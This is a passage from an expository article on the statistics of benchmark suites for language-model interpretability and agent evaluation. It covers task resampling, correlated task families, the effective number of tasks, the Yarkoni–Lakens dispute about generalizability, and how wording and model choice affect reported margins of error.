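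Resampling whole tasks is another option, and two recent evaluations of AI agents use it. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples tasks because repeated attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning systems, resamples tasks within each research category to measure how much a ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap on circuits that drew new samples of prompts within each task, so it measured only how stable the result was for that task.

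Bootstrap resampling of tasks is unreliable with only five tasks. If one method wins on all five, it also wins in every resample, so the interval excludes zero even though the sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625. For the suite with a correct margin of 0.25, the bootstrap would give only about 0.16.

### Tasks that count for less than one

All these calculations assume the tasks are independent. But two tasks may both fail because they share a template that splits a word badly, or both succeed because they share a mechanism that the method happens to suit. In either case, the second task adds less information than the first.

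Suppose a suite contains families of *m* related tasks, and a share ρ of the between-task variance lies between families. The effective number of tasks is then

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 20 tasks in four families of five, with ρ = 0.5, the effective number of tasks is 20/3, or about 6.7. Only four family averages are available to estimate the spread between families, which raises the multiplier to 3.18. With the standard deviations used earlier, the margin is 0.25, the same as for five unrelated tasks.

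The problem is worse when task families differ in size. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 11 tasks, eight of which were translation tasks. If ρ were 0.5 among those eight and the other three were unrelated, the 11 tasks would count as about 3.1 independent tasks. Averaging the translation tasks into one score before averaging it with the other three would raise the effective number to about 4.5. It would also change what the overall average measures, because translation would have a quarter of the weight instead of almost three quarters.

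In the extreme case, ρ is 1 and each family counts as a single task. Copying records has this effect. The 1,000 tracing samples repeat 200 rules five times, so they contain no more information than the 200 originals, but treating them as independent would make the standard error less than half as large. *Independence and generalizability in linguistics* (Winter and Grice, 2021) gives the example of 28 data points from four people, where the sample size for a conclusion about people is four.

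Task labels are a poor guide to how much tasks overlap. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses the scores of many models to estimate how many independent things a benchmark measures. The estimate is 1 if a single pattern explains all the differences between models, and equals the number of tasks if scores on the tasks vary independently and by equal amounts. It was 1.7 for a leaderboard of six benchmarks, partly because scores on two of them had a correlation of 0.96. It was 1.5 for a test with 20 categories of function calling, in which models call external software.

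The measure applies most directly to comparisons between methods. If two tasks always rank methods in the same order, winning on both is closer to one win than two. But the measure needs scores from many methods or models, which small interpretability suites rarely have. Five tasks and ten methods would give a value of only 3.3 even if the tasks had nothing in common, by Sha and Zhao's approximate formula for random scores, *TN*/(*T* + *N*). A low value is not a defect in a suite meant to measure a single ability.

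### Whether the tasks are a sample at all

The obvious objection to these formulas is that σ²/*k* is the variance of a random sample, and nobody drew the tasks at random.

The right margin of error depends partly on the claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) describes data from 100 groups. If those groups are the whole population, the ordinary standard error is right and the grouped one is too large. If they are a random sample from 1,000 groups, the grouped error is right. For a suite of *k* tasks from a population of *K*, multiplying the between-task term by (1 − *k*/*K*) accounts for this. When the suite contains the whole population, the term disappears, leaving only the prompt error. The margin of 0.02 is therefore correct for the claim "the method averages 0.70 on these five tasks", and the margin of 0.25 applies to the claim about tasks in general.

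Yarkoni draws the same distinction in terms of repeating a study. A factor is fixed if changing it would change the research question, and random if a repetition could use different examples of it. A study comparing Chinese and Korean learners of English needs those two languages, as Winter and Grice point out, but a study of language learners in general could use others. Andrew Gelman, who mostly agrees with Yarkoni in a blog post, *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, advises against using the terms “fixed” and “random” because fields define them differently.

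Daniel Lakens and co-authors reject the approach altogether in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022). They argue that a study can't be treated as a sample from all possible ways to measure a psychological concept, because nobody can define that full set. Language-model tasks pose a similar difficulty, since there is no complete list of them. Lakens and his co-authors hold that science already has established ways to judge how far a finding generalises, including attempts to refute it. In an earlier review of Yarkoni's preprint, Lakens explained that researchers state a general hypothesis and then test it, rather than deriving it from the data, and that they extend a study to new conditions to make the test more severe.

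Yarkoni replied to that review in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)* (2020). A failed prediction can count against a theory, but a successful one doesn't prove it, because other theories may predict the same result. The success is good evidence only if it would have been unlikely were the theory false. To judge this, the researcher must know which population the *p*-value describes, and so is generalising from a sample after all. Yarkoni adds that six correct predictions of an effect's direction, which have a 1/64 probability by chance, may still be weak evidence if rival explanations predict the same directions. Six wins for a new circuit method would have the same weakness if, for example, its inventors had tuned only their own method on those tasks.

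Yarkoni's argument is stronger for most claims about methods. Attempted refutation suits universal claims, but "usually works" and "is better on average" are claims about rates, and testing a rate requires some idea of the population it covers. Lakens and co-authors are right that nobody can define that population exactly, but this is at least as much a problem for whoever makes the broad claim as for whoever calculates its margin of error.

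An advantage of the view that testing means attempted refutation is that it explains why a hand-built suite of five tasks, picked because the method is likely to fail on them, can be a more severe test than five random tasks.

### Varying one factor that should not matter

An easier way to test a broad claim is to change one thing that the claim implies is irrelevant. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 (2023) how many times a word appeared in a list of 20 words, using 500 random lists for each version of the question. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. The 95% margin of error for the lower score is 4.4 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference. With the question first, changing the listed words from "mango" and "peach" to "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered the score from 48.2% to 29.6%.

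The usual margin of error accounts only for the choice of lists, so Ball and colleagues describe it as a lower limit on the true margin for a claim about whether GPT-4 can count. A single change in wording was enough to refute the assumption that wording doesn't matter, so they didn't need a population of wordings or a random sample from one.

An experiment of this kind is much less informative when the result doesn't change, because it rules out one factor and leaves all the others untested. Yarkoni's main example is a replication study of eyewitness memory with over 2,000 participants at 31 sites. People who described a criminal's face after watching a video were worse at identifying him later. The researchers called the effect robust, but every participant at every site had watched the same video, so the study could not have shown whether the effect was specific to that video.

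No analysis can estimate the variation between videos from a single video, so Yarkoni recalculated the result assuming various amounts of it. A variance of 0.05 was enough to make the interval for the effect include zero. The variance between sites, which all used the same video, was larger, at 0.075. The calculation shows how little variation between videos would undermine the general conclusion, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to this video.

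Suites that use a single model have the same gap. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses what a mechanism found in particular models implies about models outside the sample. Using *m* models adds a term σ²<sub>model</sub>/*m* to the variance formula. With one model, this term is largest and cannot be estimated from the data. If the standard deviation between models were 0.10, the standard error of the five-task average would rise from 0.090 to 0.134.

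### Using the numbers for a hand-built suite

For a hand-built suite, the margin is the error one would expect in the ideal case, where the tasks are a random sample from a population with the same spread. This makes it useful for rejecting claims. If five randomly drawn tasks could not show that one method is better than another, five tasks chosen for convenience don't show it either, unless there is another reason to think they represent the rest, such as an explanation of the mechanism.

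A narrow margin of error is only weak evidence for a claim, because the tasks may be unrepresentative. Suppose a researcher tests a method on 100 tasks chosen for convenience, and the method scores 0.10 higher on such tasks than on others. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin is only 0.04, but the estimate is 0.10 too high for the other tasks. Adding more convenient tasks would narrow the margin without reducing that error. Convenient tasks also tend to resemble each other, so their standard deviation may understate how much scores vary across tasks in general.

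The margin of error can also be too wide. A suite that fills a grid of task properties may represent the population better than five random draws would, but the ordinary formula doesn't account for this. If each cell's share of the population is known and each cell has at least two randomly drawn tasks, one can calculate a margin from the spread of results within cells. Without those conditions, the benefit is plausible but can't be quantified.

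A study with only one task can't measure how much results vary across tasks, but Yarkoni's method still applies. Suppose a new method beats an old one by 0.05 on IOI, measured with so many prompts that sampling error is negligible. If the true difference between the methods varies across tasks with a standard deviation above about 0.026, the 95% interval for the average difference includes zero. The five differences between the two invented circuit methods had a standard deviation of 0.075, nearly three times that threshold. The researcher can publish the threshold with the result so that readers who know of other tasks can judge whether the variation is likely to be that small.
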